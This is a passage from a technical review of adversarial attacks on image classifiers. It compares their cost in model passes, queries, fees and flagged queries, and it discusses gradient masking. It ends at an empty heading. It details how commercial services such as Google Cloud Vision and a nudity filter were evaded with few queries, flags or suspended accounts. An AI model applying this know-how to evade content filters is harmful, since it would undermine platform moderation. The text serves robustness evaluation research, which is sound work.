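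The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues counted an average of about 200 passes per image on models with no robust accuracy, about 3,600 on models with 35.5%, and 7,006 on one with 71.1%. These averages are consistent with at most 200 passes for an image that fails at once and roughly 9,800 for one that withstands all four attacks. Most of the computation therefore goes into images for which the attacks find no adversarial example.

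### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Early comparisons did not give each attack the same amount of computation. DEEPSEC, a testing platform from 2019, ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models and computed 12 metrics of how useful the attacks were. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) object that DEEPSEC used a single arbitrary perturbation budget and had no metric for ranking the attacks, and they note that it drew heavy criticism for errors in its code.

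AttackBench counts each attack's passes through the model and stops the attack after 2,000 passes per image, keeping the best altered image found. A limit on iterations would be less fair, because one iteration takes two passes in some attacks and many more in others. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They scored each attack by its optimality, which compares its results with the best results of all the attacks combined. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm.

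| Attack | Passes | Runtime (s) | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 60 | 8 | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 257 | 64 | 46.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 1,530 | 712 | 97.5% |
| Primal-dual proximal gradient descent | 1,984 | 285 | 90.8% |
| Basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) | 1,988 | 692 | 94.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,961 | 2,314 | 62.5% |

The fast gradient sign method needs 60 passes because it tries many perturbation budgets to find the smallest that works. The rows for this method, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner each show the weakest implementation found for that attack.

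The Carlini–Wagner attack used almost all of the 2,000 passes allowed and scored no better than the fast gradient sign method. But most implementations of it run 10,000 steps by default, several times over, so the researchers had to shorten it to fit the cap. The cap favours attacks that converge early, so a larger one could change the ranking.

Two implementations of the same attack can also perform very differently. Under the L1 norm, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in the ART library, which by default starts the search five times and so runs out of passes before trying the smaller budgets. On ImageNet under L∞, one library's version scored 97% and the original 39.1%, apparently mainly because they used different losses. Giving the attack's name and the number of passes is therefore not enough to describe a test fully.

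No attack reached 100%, which suggests that evaluators should combine several.

### The attack frontier and its index

Scionis and colleagues took up that idea with minimum-norm attacks. For each image, they run a pool of attacks and record the smallest misleading change that any of them finds. The attack frontier is the robustness–perturbation curve drawn from these changes. It is the lowest curve the pool can produce, and so the pool's tightest upper bound on robustness.

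To score one attack, they measure the area under its curve from a budget of zero up to ε_min, the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A stronger attack has a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index compares this area with that of the frontier:

index = (c · ε_min − area under the attack's curve) / (c · ε_min − area under the frontier)

Here c is the clean accuracy, and c · ε_min is the area left by an attack that never succeeds within the range. The index is therefore 0 for such an attack and 1 for one that matches the frontier on every image.

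An invented example shows how this works. A model classifies four of five images correctly, so c is 0.8. Attacks A and B find these smallest changes, in brightness levels:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4.4 | 83% |
| Attack B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 4.6 | 75% |
| Frontier | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4.0 | 100% |

The curve drops by one fifth at each image's smallest change, so the area under it is the sum of the changes divided by five. The frontier reaches zero at 8 levels, so B's change of 12 levels counts as 8. An attack that always failed would have an area of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Attack A's index is (6.4 − 4.4) / (6.4 − 4.0) = 83%, and B's is (6.4 − 4.6) / (6.4 − 4.0) = 75%.

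Attack A looks stronger at a budget of 3 levels, where it leaves 60% robust accuracy and B leaves 80%, but B looks stronger at 5 levels, where it leaves 40% and A leaves 60%. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller change for each image gives the whole frontier, which neither attack gives alone.

A single very resistant image stretches the range used to compute the index and pushes all the scores towards 100%. If image 4 needed 40 levels under both attacks, for example, A's index would rise from 83% to 98%, although A would still need 6 levels on image 2, where 4 are enough. Small differences between published scores near 100% can therefore hide sizeable differences on individual images.

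### What 4,000 or 12,000 passes achieve

Scionis and colleagues used 17 of their 30 defended models to build their ensembles. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes wherever they raise the average index most per extra pass. Each addition can be a new attack, a longer run, a restart or a run aimed at a particular wrong label. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because longer runs rarely find anything better. The resulting ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, and each larger ensemble extends the previous one.

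The researchers then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the other 13 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table's reference budget is the usual one for each norm and dataset.

| 13 held-out models | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's passes per image at the reference budget | 219–3,682 | 372–7,006 | 192–6,691 |
| Index at least as good as AutoAttack's, 4,000 passes | 8 | 12 | 9 |
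| Index at least as good as AutoAttack's, 12,000 passes | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy as low as AutoAttack's or lower, 12,000 passes | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The ensembles did best under the L2 norm, where 4,000 passes were enough to match or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 models. Scionis and colleagues compare this with AutoAttack's maximum of 7,566 passes, but that maximum comes from one of the models they used to build the ensembles. On the held-out models, AutoAttack took at most 7,006 passes, and on six of them it took fewer than 4,000. The ensembles therefore needed fewer passes than AutoAttack on the more robust CIFAR-10 models, but not on the ImageNet models.

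These counts also cover AutoAttack at only one perturbation budget. To get a curve, the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. A full curve from AutoAttack therefore takes much more computation than the counts in the table, and the straight lines make its index approximate. Under L∞ the two methods' scores often differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the approximation could determine which method scores better in some comparisons.

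At the reference budget, AutoAttack did better under L∞, finding a lower robust accuracy than the 12,000-pass ensemble on eight of the 13 models. The average difference over all 13 was only 0.2 points. The ensembles are designed to do well along the whole curve, so this comparison favours AutoAttack. Someone who only wants the usual L∞ figure has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

The benefit of extra computation varies just as much. For one of the leading CIFAR-10 models under L∞, robust accuracy was 67.8% with AutoAttack and with all three ensembles. For an ImageNet model under L2, robust accuracy was 20.3% with AutoAttack, 16.8% with the 4,000-pass ensemble and 15.5% with the 12,000-pass ensemble. The longest of these attacks therefore succeeded on nearly a quarter of the images on which AutoAttack had failed. Scionis and colleagues think that extra passes find so little under L∞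 because robustness tests and adversarial training already use that norm so widely.

A tester can use the upper bound to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, further passes can only lower the new model's curve. Scionis and colleagues show an example where the tester can reject the new model after a third of the full computation.

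### Rankings that depend on the budget

The ranking of defences changes with the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, as it does on ImageNet. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the models moved at least five places in the ranking.

The proposed Defense Optimality Index avoids choosing a single budget. For each image, it takes the largest change that any of the models withstands, as measured by the ensemble, and these values form a defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under that frontier. Since each area is an average of per-image distances, the index equals the average size of the smallest change that misleads the model, divided by the same average for the best model on each image.

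The new index can rank models differently from the usual robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model ranks third at the standard L∞ budget, with 66.5% robust accuracy compared with 67.8% for the two leaders. It ranks first by the new index, with 87.7% compared with 83.8% and 83.7%. However, it ranks only 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

The number of passes hardly changed the order of the models. The 4,000-, 8,000- and 12,000-pass ensembles ranked them identically in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. But an average gives weight to images that need very large changes, including changes a person would easily see, so a buyer who cares only about faint changes would do better to look at the left-hand end of the curve.

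### Optimal within the pool

Both indices depend on which attacks the evaluators tried. Suppose a third attack joins the invented example above and finds changes of 3, 5, 4 and 6 levels. The frontier drops to 2, 4, 4 and 6, and attack A's index falls from 83% to 50%, though A performs as before. The index for A and B together falls from 100% to 75%. An index of 99% means an attack comes close to the best known results, which may still be far from the true worst case.

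Scionis and colleagues define their frontier with a pool of attacks that excludes AutoAttack, so the frontier leaves out any smaller change that AutoAttack found. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, and such attacks can fail badly on a defence that hides its gradients.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* gives some idea of how many attacks a small pool leaves out. The researchers split eight known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, optimiser, norm and random start, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these attacks on seven datasets. Three contain images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), and the others cover malware, phishing and network intrusion.

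Some of the new combinations beat the familiar attacks. The best L2 combination pushed accuracy on MNIST below 1% with half the change to the images that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed. Under L∞, the improvement over the best known attack was only 8%.

No single attack was best at every budget, so the paper compares each one with a theoretical Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses whichever attack leaves the model with the lowest accuracy at each budget. Attack rankings from CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the other datasets under any norm, but L∞ rankings from MNIST carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, which has images of the same size.

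Adversarial training also changed which attacks worked best. On MNIST under L2, the ten best attacks against the undefended model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. An evaluator who tests a defended model only with the attacks that were strongest against an undefended one may therefore greatly overestimate the defence.

The paper's budget, which counts computing time as well as the size of the change, has this form:

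budget used = size of the change + θ · computing time

The weight on computation time, θ, ranged from 0, where time doesn't count, to 2. On MNIST, the L∞ rankings stayed much the same at every weight, but under L0, attacks that ranked well at θ = 0 often no longer did once time had any weight. Computing the gradient of every class score, rather than of a single loss, makes an attack much slower.

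The sum of a distance and a time is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the units and the machine. Doubling the graphics card's speed would have the same effect as halving θ. The formula is useful for testing whether a ranking stays the same when time is included, but a value such as θ = 1 has no fixed meaning outside that laboratory.

### Passes, seconds and operations

Passes are easy to count and don't depend on the machine. But one pass through a large network takes far more arithmetic than one through a small network, and a simple count treats forward and backward passes as equal. Work on language models has used two different estimates of their relative computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses an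 estimate that equates a backward pass to about one forward pass when the attacker needs the gradient only for the input and not for the model's weights.

Comparisons with AutoAttack depend on how many forward passes a backward pass counts as. An ensemble that uses 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes does the work of 6,000 forward passes if a backward pass counts as two, and 4,000 if it counts as one. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses 5,000 forward passes and no backward passes, so it takes less computation than the ensemble in the first case and more in the second.

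Running time includes everything that slows the attacker down, but it depends on the quality of the code and the hardware as well as the attack's difficulty. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, one library's basic iterative method took 692 seconds for 1,988 passes, while another library's PGD took 282 seconds for 1,990. The two attacks differ only in PGD's random start, so most of the gap must come from the software or the load on the shared computers.

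Counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, accounts for the size of the model and allows comparison across machines. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer this measure because the graphics card, software and batch size can change the elapsed time by orders of magnitude without making the attack any harder. However, the count doesn't show how much of the work can run in parallel. An attacker with enough graphics cards can run ten restarts at once, but each iteration of a single search has to wait for the one before. Researchers also usually estimate the count from a formula. The common one for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the length of the text, which doesn't suit an image network that applies the same weights at many positions.

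*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records forward passes, elapsed time and operations separately, because an attack may be efficient by one measure but not another. Image evaluations could do the same with little extra work.

In practice, all three counts tend to leave out the computation done before the finished attack runs. Scionis and colleagues ran their whole pool of attacks on the 17 training models to assemble a 4,000-pass ensemble. Including restarts and runs aimed at particular labels, that preparation took up to 15,000 passes per image for each attack method in the pool. A later tester who downloads the ensemble doesn't have to repeat it.

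## How many queries does an attack need when the model is hidden?

An attacker who can't see inside a model can't compute its gradients. The attacker can instead learn from the model's answers to queries, or attack a different model and hope the altered image also fools the hidden one. On ImageNet classifiers, published counts range from zero queries to a median of 2.7 million per image. The number depends mainly on what the attacker sees, which error the attacker wants and how much the image may change.

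### Learning from confidence scores

Many services return a score with each label. An attacker can estimate how the score changes with one pixel value by querying the model with that value slightly raised and slightly lowered, then comparing the scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, note that estimating the full gradient, which is the slopes for every value, would take 536,406 queries for a 299 × 299 colour picture. Chen (2017), in *ZOO*, made the idea workable by estimating slopes for only some of the values at a time and favouring the important ones.

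Ilyas and colleagues change all the values at once. They draw random noise patterns u, query the image with a little of each pattern added and then subtracted, and combine the results:

gradient ≈ average over the patterns of [s(x + σu) − s(x − σu)] / (2σ) · u

Here, s is the score of the label the attacker wants, and σ is a small number. If the score for "dog" is 0.12 with a pattern added and 0.10 with it subtracted, that pattern gets a positive weight. A pattern that doesn't change the score gets a weight of zero. The attacker then uses the estimate in projected gradient descent as if it were the real gradient.

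Other attacks don't estimate a gradient. SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), adds a small step to the image in a random direction. If the correct label's score doesn't fall, it tries subtracting the step instead. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are at right angles to one another, T steps of size 0.2 change the image by at most 0.2 × √T in L2 distance. For example, 400 steps take about 580 queries and change the image by at most 4.

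Square Attack, the query-based member of AutoAttack, starts with vertical stripes and then recolours randomly placed squares, keeping each square that brings the model closer to an error. Nearly every pixel value stays at the limit of the L∞ budget throughout. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) explains that squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters each cover a small square of the image. In its tests on a ResNet-50, the attack needed a mean of 401 queries when it changed scattered random pixels and 73 when it changed uniformly coloured squares. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

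### Learning from labels alone

If the service returns only its top label, most small changes to an image leave the output the same. A label-only attack therefore starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original mixed with heavy noise, and works back towards the original. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), does this by taking random steps along the boundary between right and wrong answers and rejecting any that restore the correct label.

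*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) gets more out of each query by repeating three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** Search between the misclassified image and the original by repeated halving, until two nearly identical images get different labels.
2. **Estimate a direction.** Query a batch of slightly altered copies of the boundary image, 100 in the first round. Count each noise pattern as +1 if the copy is misclassified and −1 if not, and average them. The result points away from the correct label.
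3. **Step and return.** Move in that direction, then search back towards the original for a closer point on the boundary.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes current label-only attacks as finding a starting direction, then refining it while shrinking the change to the image. Such an attack has a misclassified image from the start, so its success rate is always 100% when there is no limit on the size of the change.

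### Attacking a surrogate instead

An attacker can build a transfer attack on a surrogate model without querying the target. The attack works when the two models make similar mistakes, and it is much better at causing any error than at producing a chosen one. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, that used several surrogates but transferred only 18% of its targeted examples.

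Attackers can also combine the methods by using surrogates to propose changes and a few queries to choose between them.

### What a query count leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues show how much the feedback from the model matters. They attacked the same Inception v3 network on ImageNet three times, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and a random target label for each image.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
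|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

The label-only attack took more than 200 times as many queries as the attack with full scores. The label-only figures come from 100 images, while the figures for the other attacks come from 1,000.

The perturbation budget and the attacker's goal matter about as much. The next table gives the median L2 change that label-only attacks reached after a fixed number of queries in the HopSkipJump paper's tests of a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures.

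| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any error | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, any error | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For pictures of this size, an L2 change of 9.75 means a typical change of 6.4 brightness levels per pixel value, and an L2 change of 2.30 means 1.5 levels. HopSkipJump needs 1,000 queries if the evaluator accepts the larger change, and 5,000 if only the smaller one is acceptable. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, the change after 20,000 queries was still larger than the change after 1,000 queries when any wrong label was enough.

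Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, so taking the success rate into account can reverse a comparison between attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with a version of SimBA on Inception v3, with an L2 budget of 5 and a cap of 10,000 queries.

| | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images where the attack failed | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean queries, each attack's own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
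| Mean queries, images where every attack tested succeeded | 647 | 352 |
| Mean queries per image if each failure uses all 10,000 (calculated) | 3,970 | 1,732 |

SimBA appears to need fewer queries in the second row only because its average excludes the hard images it failed on, which take many queries. On the same images, Square Attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA.

A few difficult images raise the mean number of queries a lot, so the median is a better guide for someone who wants to alter one picture. For someone who wants to alter thousands, the total number of queries depends on the mean.

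### The fall in query counts, 2017 to 2020

The table below compares attacks that try to cause any misclassification by a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The score-based rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used an L∞ budget of 0.05, 1,000 images and a cap of 10,000 queries. The label-based rows come from *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), which used 500 images and counted the queries needed to reduce the median L2 change to 10.

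| Attack | What the attacker sees | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (2018) | Scores | 727 | 136 | 1.4% |
| SignHunter (2020) | Scores | 129 | 39 | 0.1% |
| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Label | – | 4,555 | – |
| Opt (2018) | Label | – | 9,731 | – |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | Label | – | 2,873 | – |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Label | – | 1,752 | – |

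Settings match within each group but not between them, so the table doesn't give the exact price of losing the scores.

*Prior Convictions* (2018) introduced Bandits, which exploits the fact that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that images have a regular structure. In Guo and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, Ilyas and colleagues' earlier attack took a mean of 28,174 queries with 85.4% success, and Bandits took 5,251 with 80.5%. The number of queries that score-based attacks needed thus fell about fivefold with Bandits and another tenfold with Square Attack, although the two comparisons use different norms.

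The absolute numbers are less dependable than the ratios. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran Bandits on a ResNet-50, with an L2 budget of 5, which is close to the average change in Guo and colleagues' test. They got a mean of 939 queries, compared with 5,251 in Guo and colleagues' test. Different settings, query caps or treatment of failed images could each explain part of that gap.

The gain from the Boundary Attack to HopSkipJump is also uncertain. It is a factor of 2.6 in the table, but in the HopSkipJump paper's tests, the Boundary Attack still did far worse with 5,000 queries than HopSkipJump did with 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues added some later optimisations to the attacks, which may have helped the older one more.

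RayS, a newer label-only attack, needs far fewer queries than HopSkipJump under the L∞ norm. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 328 queries for RayS and 3,591 for HopSkipJump to reach a median change of 8/255. Hiding the scores therefore adds much less protection than one would infer from the 2018 figure of 2.7 million queries, at least when the attacker will accept any error.

### The figures of 2025 and 2026

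Square Attack was still the leading attack on average query count in September 2026. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) measured it again on ImageNet while testing a new score-based attack.

| Square Attack on | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

The Inception figures are close to the 2019 mean of 197 and median of 24, which *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also uses as its baseline. ViT is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches instead of scanning it with small filters. The median for ViT is three times higher. The 2026 paper attributes this to the opening stripes, which work well on convolutional networks but not on transformers.

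The new attack needs more queries than Square Attack on average, but far fewer on difficult images. On the hardest 5% of images, Square Attack took a mean of 2,779 queries and a median of 2,442. A limit of, say, 1,000 queries per image would therefore stop many attacks on those images but very few on the others.

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a label-only attack that is more query-efficient than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The attack searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, using momentum from earlier steps to anticipate where the search is heading.

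### Attacks on commercial services

A commercial service is harder to attack than a laboratory model. Ilyas and colleagues note that Google Cloud Vision, which labels uploaded pictures, has thousands of labels but no public list of them, returns only some of the labels for each picture, and gives scores that are not probabilities. They still altered a photograph of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, using an L∞ budget of 0.1. This shows that a targeted attack was possible in 2018, but they report no query count or success rate.

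In a larger test on the same service, Guo and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 random images. SimBA succeeded on 70% within 5,000 calls, while a label-only attack reached 25%. With only 50 images, the margin of error on the 70% is about 13 points either way. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) set the same goal and also limited its test to 50 images because of the service's charges. Debenedetti and colleagues note that some other evaluations of commercial systems used only three to five images.

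Surrogate models sharply reduced the number of queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates and adjusted the attack after each response from the service. *StyLess* (2023) used one surrogate, a ResNet-50, and no feedback from the service, which made it practical to test 1,000 images.

| Attack on Google Cloud Vision | Images | Goal | Queries per image | Success rate |
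|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | 1 shown | Chosen label | Not reported | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | 50 | Remove the top three labels | Up to 5,000 | 70% |
| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, 2022 | 100 | Change the top label | 2.9 on average | 91% |
| *StyLess*, 2023 | 1,000 | Change the top label | None to build the attack | 85.2% |

The number of queries fell from thousands to three partly because the goal changed. Changing the top label is easier than removing three labels, and may do little harm. In Ilyas and colleagues' altered picture, for example, the service's two highest labels were "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. An attack that swapped those two would count as a success in the last two rows. Google may also have changed the model between the tests.

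Even so, *StyLess* is strong evidence that hiding a model doesn't protect it well from untargeted errors. An older transfer method reached 75.6% in the same test, so the result doesn't depend on one technique.

### Converting queries into money

Guo and colleagues report that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 images in 2019. The table applies that price to the query counts above. Only the first and fourth rows describe attacks on Google's service. The other rows show what the queries in laboratory attacks would cost at the same rate.

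| Attack | Queries per image | Fee at the 2019 price |
|---|---|---|
| 20 surrogates, change the top label | 2.9 (mean) | $0.004 |
| Square Attack, any error, ResNet-50 | 73 (mean) | $0.11 |
| HopSkipJump, any error, L2 change of 10 | 1,752 (median) | $2.63 |
| SimBA, remove the top three labels | up to 5,000 | up to $7.50 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, chosen label, all scores | 11,550 (median) | $17.33 |
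| Ilyas and colleagues, chosen label, top score only | 49,624 (median) | $74.44 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, chosen label, no scores | 2,700,000 (median) | $4,050 |

Failed attacks raise the average cost of a success. If SimBA had used all 5,000 calls on each of the 50 images, the total would have been 375 dollars for 35 successes, or about 10.70 dollars per success.

Prices also differ between services. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai's 2018 rate of at least 2.40 dollars per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, the queries in the last row would cost about 6,500 dollars. Either rate would deter an attacker who needs a particular wrong label from a service that returns no scores, but hardly any attacker who will accept any wrong label.

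### Queries that the service flags

A fee treats every query alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for the systems attackers most want to evade, such as filters for nudity or malware. A harmless upload to a social network costs the user almost nothing, whereas a picture that the filter flags can lead to a suspended account. They therefore propose counting both kinds of query:

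cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of a flag

A query counts as flagged if the classifier labels it as bad, whatever the picture really shows.

Suppose two attacks each take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags 500 from attack A and 50 from attack B. At 0.15 cents per query, each attack costs $1.50 in fees. If each flag also costs the attacker 20 cents in replacement accounts, A costs $101.50 in total and B costs $11.50. The two attacks would look equal in a paper that reported only the total number of queries.

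Debenedetti and colleagues tested existing attacks on ImageNet, treating each picture's correct label as the one to evade. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged.

| Attack on a ResNet-50 | Target change | All queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Opt | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
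| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Score-based attacks get a larger share of their queries flagged. They start from the original picture and stop at the model's first error, so every query except the last gets flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned the label-only attacks. Many of the flagged queries come from searching for the boundary by repeated halving, which puts about half the queries on the flagged side. With 1,000 possible positions, halving takes about ten queries, of which five are flagged. An attacker who starts on the safe side and moves one position at a time may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to take coarse steps and then fine ones, which needs at most about 63 queries and gets at most two flagged.

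The researchers tested these changes on ImageNet, on a classifier that separates dogs from everything else, and on a nudity filter built on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The redesigned RayS reached a median change of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as ordinary RayS, but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many harmless queries. A version that used coarse and fine steps and stopped its searches early made fewer queries of both kinds on ImageNet, so some of the original queries were unnecessary.

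The trade-off is much worse under the L2 norm. On ImageNet, the redesigned HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but multiplied unflagged ones by about 1,400. Applying these factors to the counts in the table gives about 340 fewer flagged queries and 1.1 million extra queries, so the redesign helps only if avoiding one flag is worth more than about 3,300 unflagged queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query hurts an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. They base this on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in 2023. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photos in one album. They admit the estimate is an educated guess, because platforms reveal little about their filters.

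They also attacked a commercial nudity detector using 200 images. Real services accept only whole brightness levels, which rules out the very fine adjustments that laboratory attacks rely on. This detector was much harder to fool, and the attacks needed a median change of 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognizable.

| Attack on the commercial detector | All queries | Flagged | Accounts at seven flags each |
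|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The redesigned attack makes 38% more queries but needs half as many accounts. It is cheaper overall if a flag costs at least about as much as one ordinary query, which would be true on almost any moderated platform. But flagged queries carried no penalty from the detector, so the account numbers are calculated, and nobody had to evade a ban.

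The measure also doesn't account for services that check for suspicious sequences of queries. A search that moves one position at a time sends many nearly identical pictures, which these services could detect even if the filter flags only one of them. A transfer attack avoids both problems because it sends only the finished picture, though each failed attempt still adds one flag.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

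Attackers with different access can't be ranked by their query counts. *SoK*, a survey by Suya, Suri and colleagues of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023, sorts the attacks by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals, how good the attacker's initial data is, and how much of it there is.

Most of the research falls into a few combinations of these assumptions. One neglected case is a service that returns scores for only its top few labels, as Google Cloud Vision does. Suya and colleagues took methods designed for complete scores, adapted them to this case, and beat the previous best results. But their attack still did worse than attacks that see only the top label, which have less information. The weakness must therefore be in the methods, so a query count measured on such a service probably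 overstates what a better attack would need.

Some papers had also produced false rankings by giving their new attack more knowledge than the older one they compared it with. In one such case, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared when Suya and colleagues let the older query-based attack use surrogate models too.

Researchers usually give each transfer attack the same number of iterations on the surrogate. Suya and colleagues argue for equal running time instead, because a real attacker wants the most success within a given period. With equal time, some attacks with fast iterations ran more of them and reached notably higher success rates.

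Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts also leave out the computation needed to train a surrogate, which is large for ImageNet. The objection is weaker when the attacker can download a trained model, as with the ResNet-50 in *StyLess*, and stronger when the target does a specialised task that no public model covers.

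## How much expert work does it take to show that a defence fails?

Counts of passes and queries leave out the skilled work of finding out which attack to run against a new defence. Whether a defence looked robust has often depended on that work. In three re-evaluations between 2018 and 2024, specialists attacked defences with high reported robust accuracy and reduced that accuracy to near zero for many of them, within the same perturbation budgets.

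### When the attack fails but the model is weak

If the gradient that guides an attack is zero, wrong or random, the search fails, even when a very small change to the image would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that the attack's failure doesn't mean there are fewer adversarial examples.

The linear classifier from earlier has a margin of 0.5 and 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, so changing each value by 4.2 brightness levels is enough to mislead it. If the defender rounds the score to the nearest 0.001, the score is flat between jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method multiplies the budget by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image. A test with a budget of 8 levels would count the image as robust, although the smallest misleading change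 is still 4.2 levels.

The rounding gives almost no protection. If the attacker raises one pixel value by 0.2, the rounded score moves up or down by 0.002, which reveals the sign of that pixel's weight. An attacker who knows the defence can also delete the rounding step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses a finely rounded output to make the same point, that a white-box gradient attack isn't always stronger than a black-box one.

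*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences spoil the gradient and presents an attack technique to overcome each.

| Problem | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | A step that rounds values, or numerical errors | Use a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient |
| The gradient is random | The defence changes the image or the network at random each time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
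| The gradient vanishes or explodes | A very long chain of computations | Reformulate the search to avoid the chain |

Some of these failures are visible in a paper's own results. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, or an attack that still fails on some images when it can change them without limit. Another is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, because an attacker who knows more about the model should never do worse. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. The developers' white-box attack left their best model with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from another model left it with 67%.

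A defence based on error-correcting codes showed an even clearer sign that its evaluation was flawed. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. No classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. The developers had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients.

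### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

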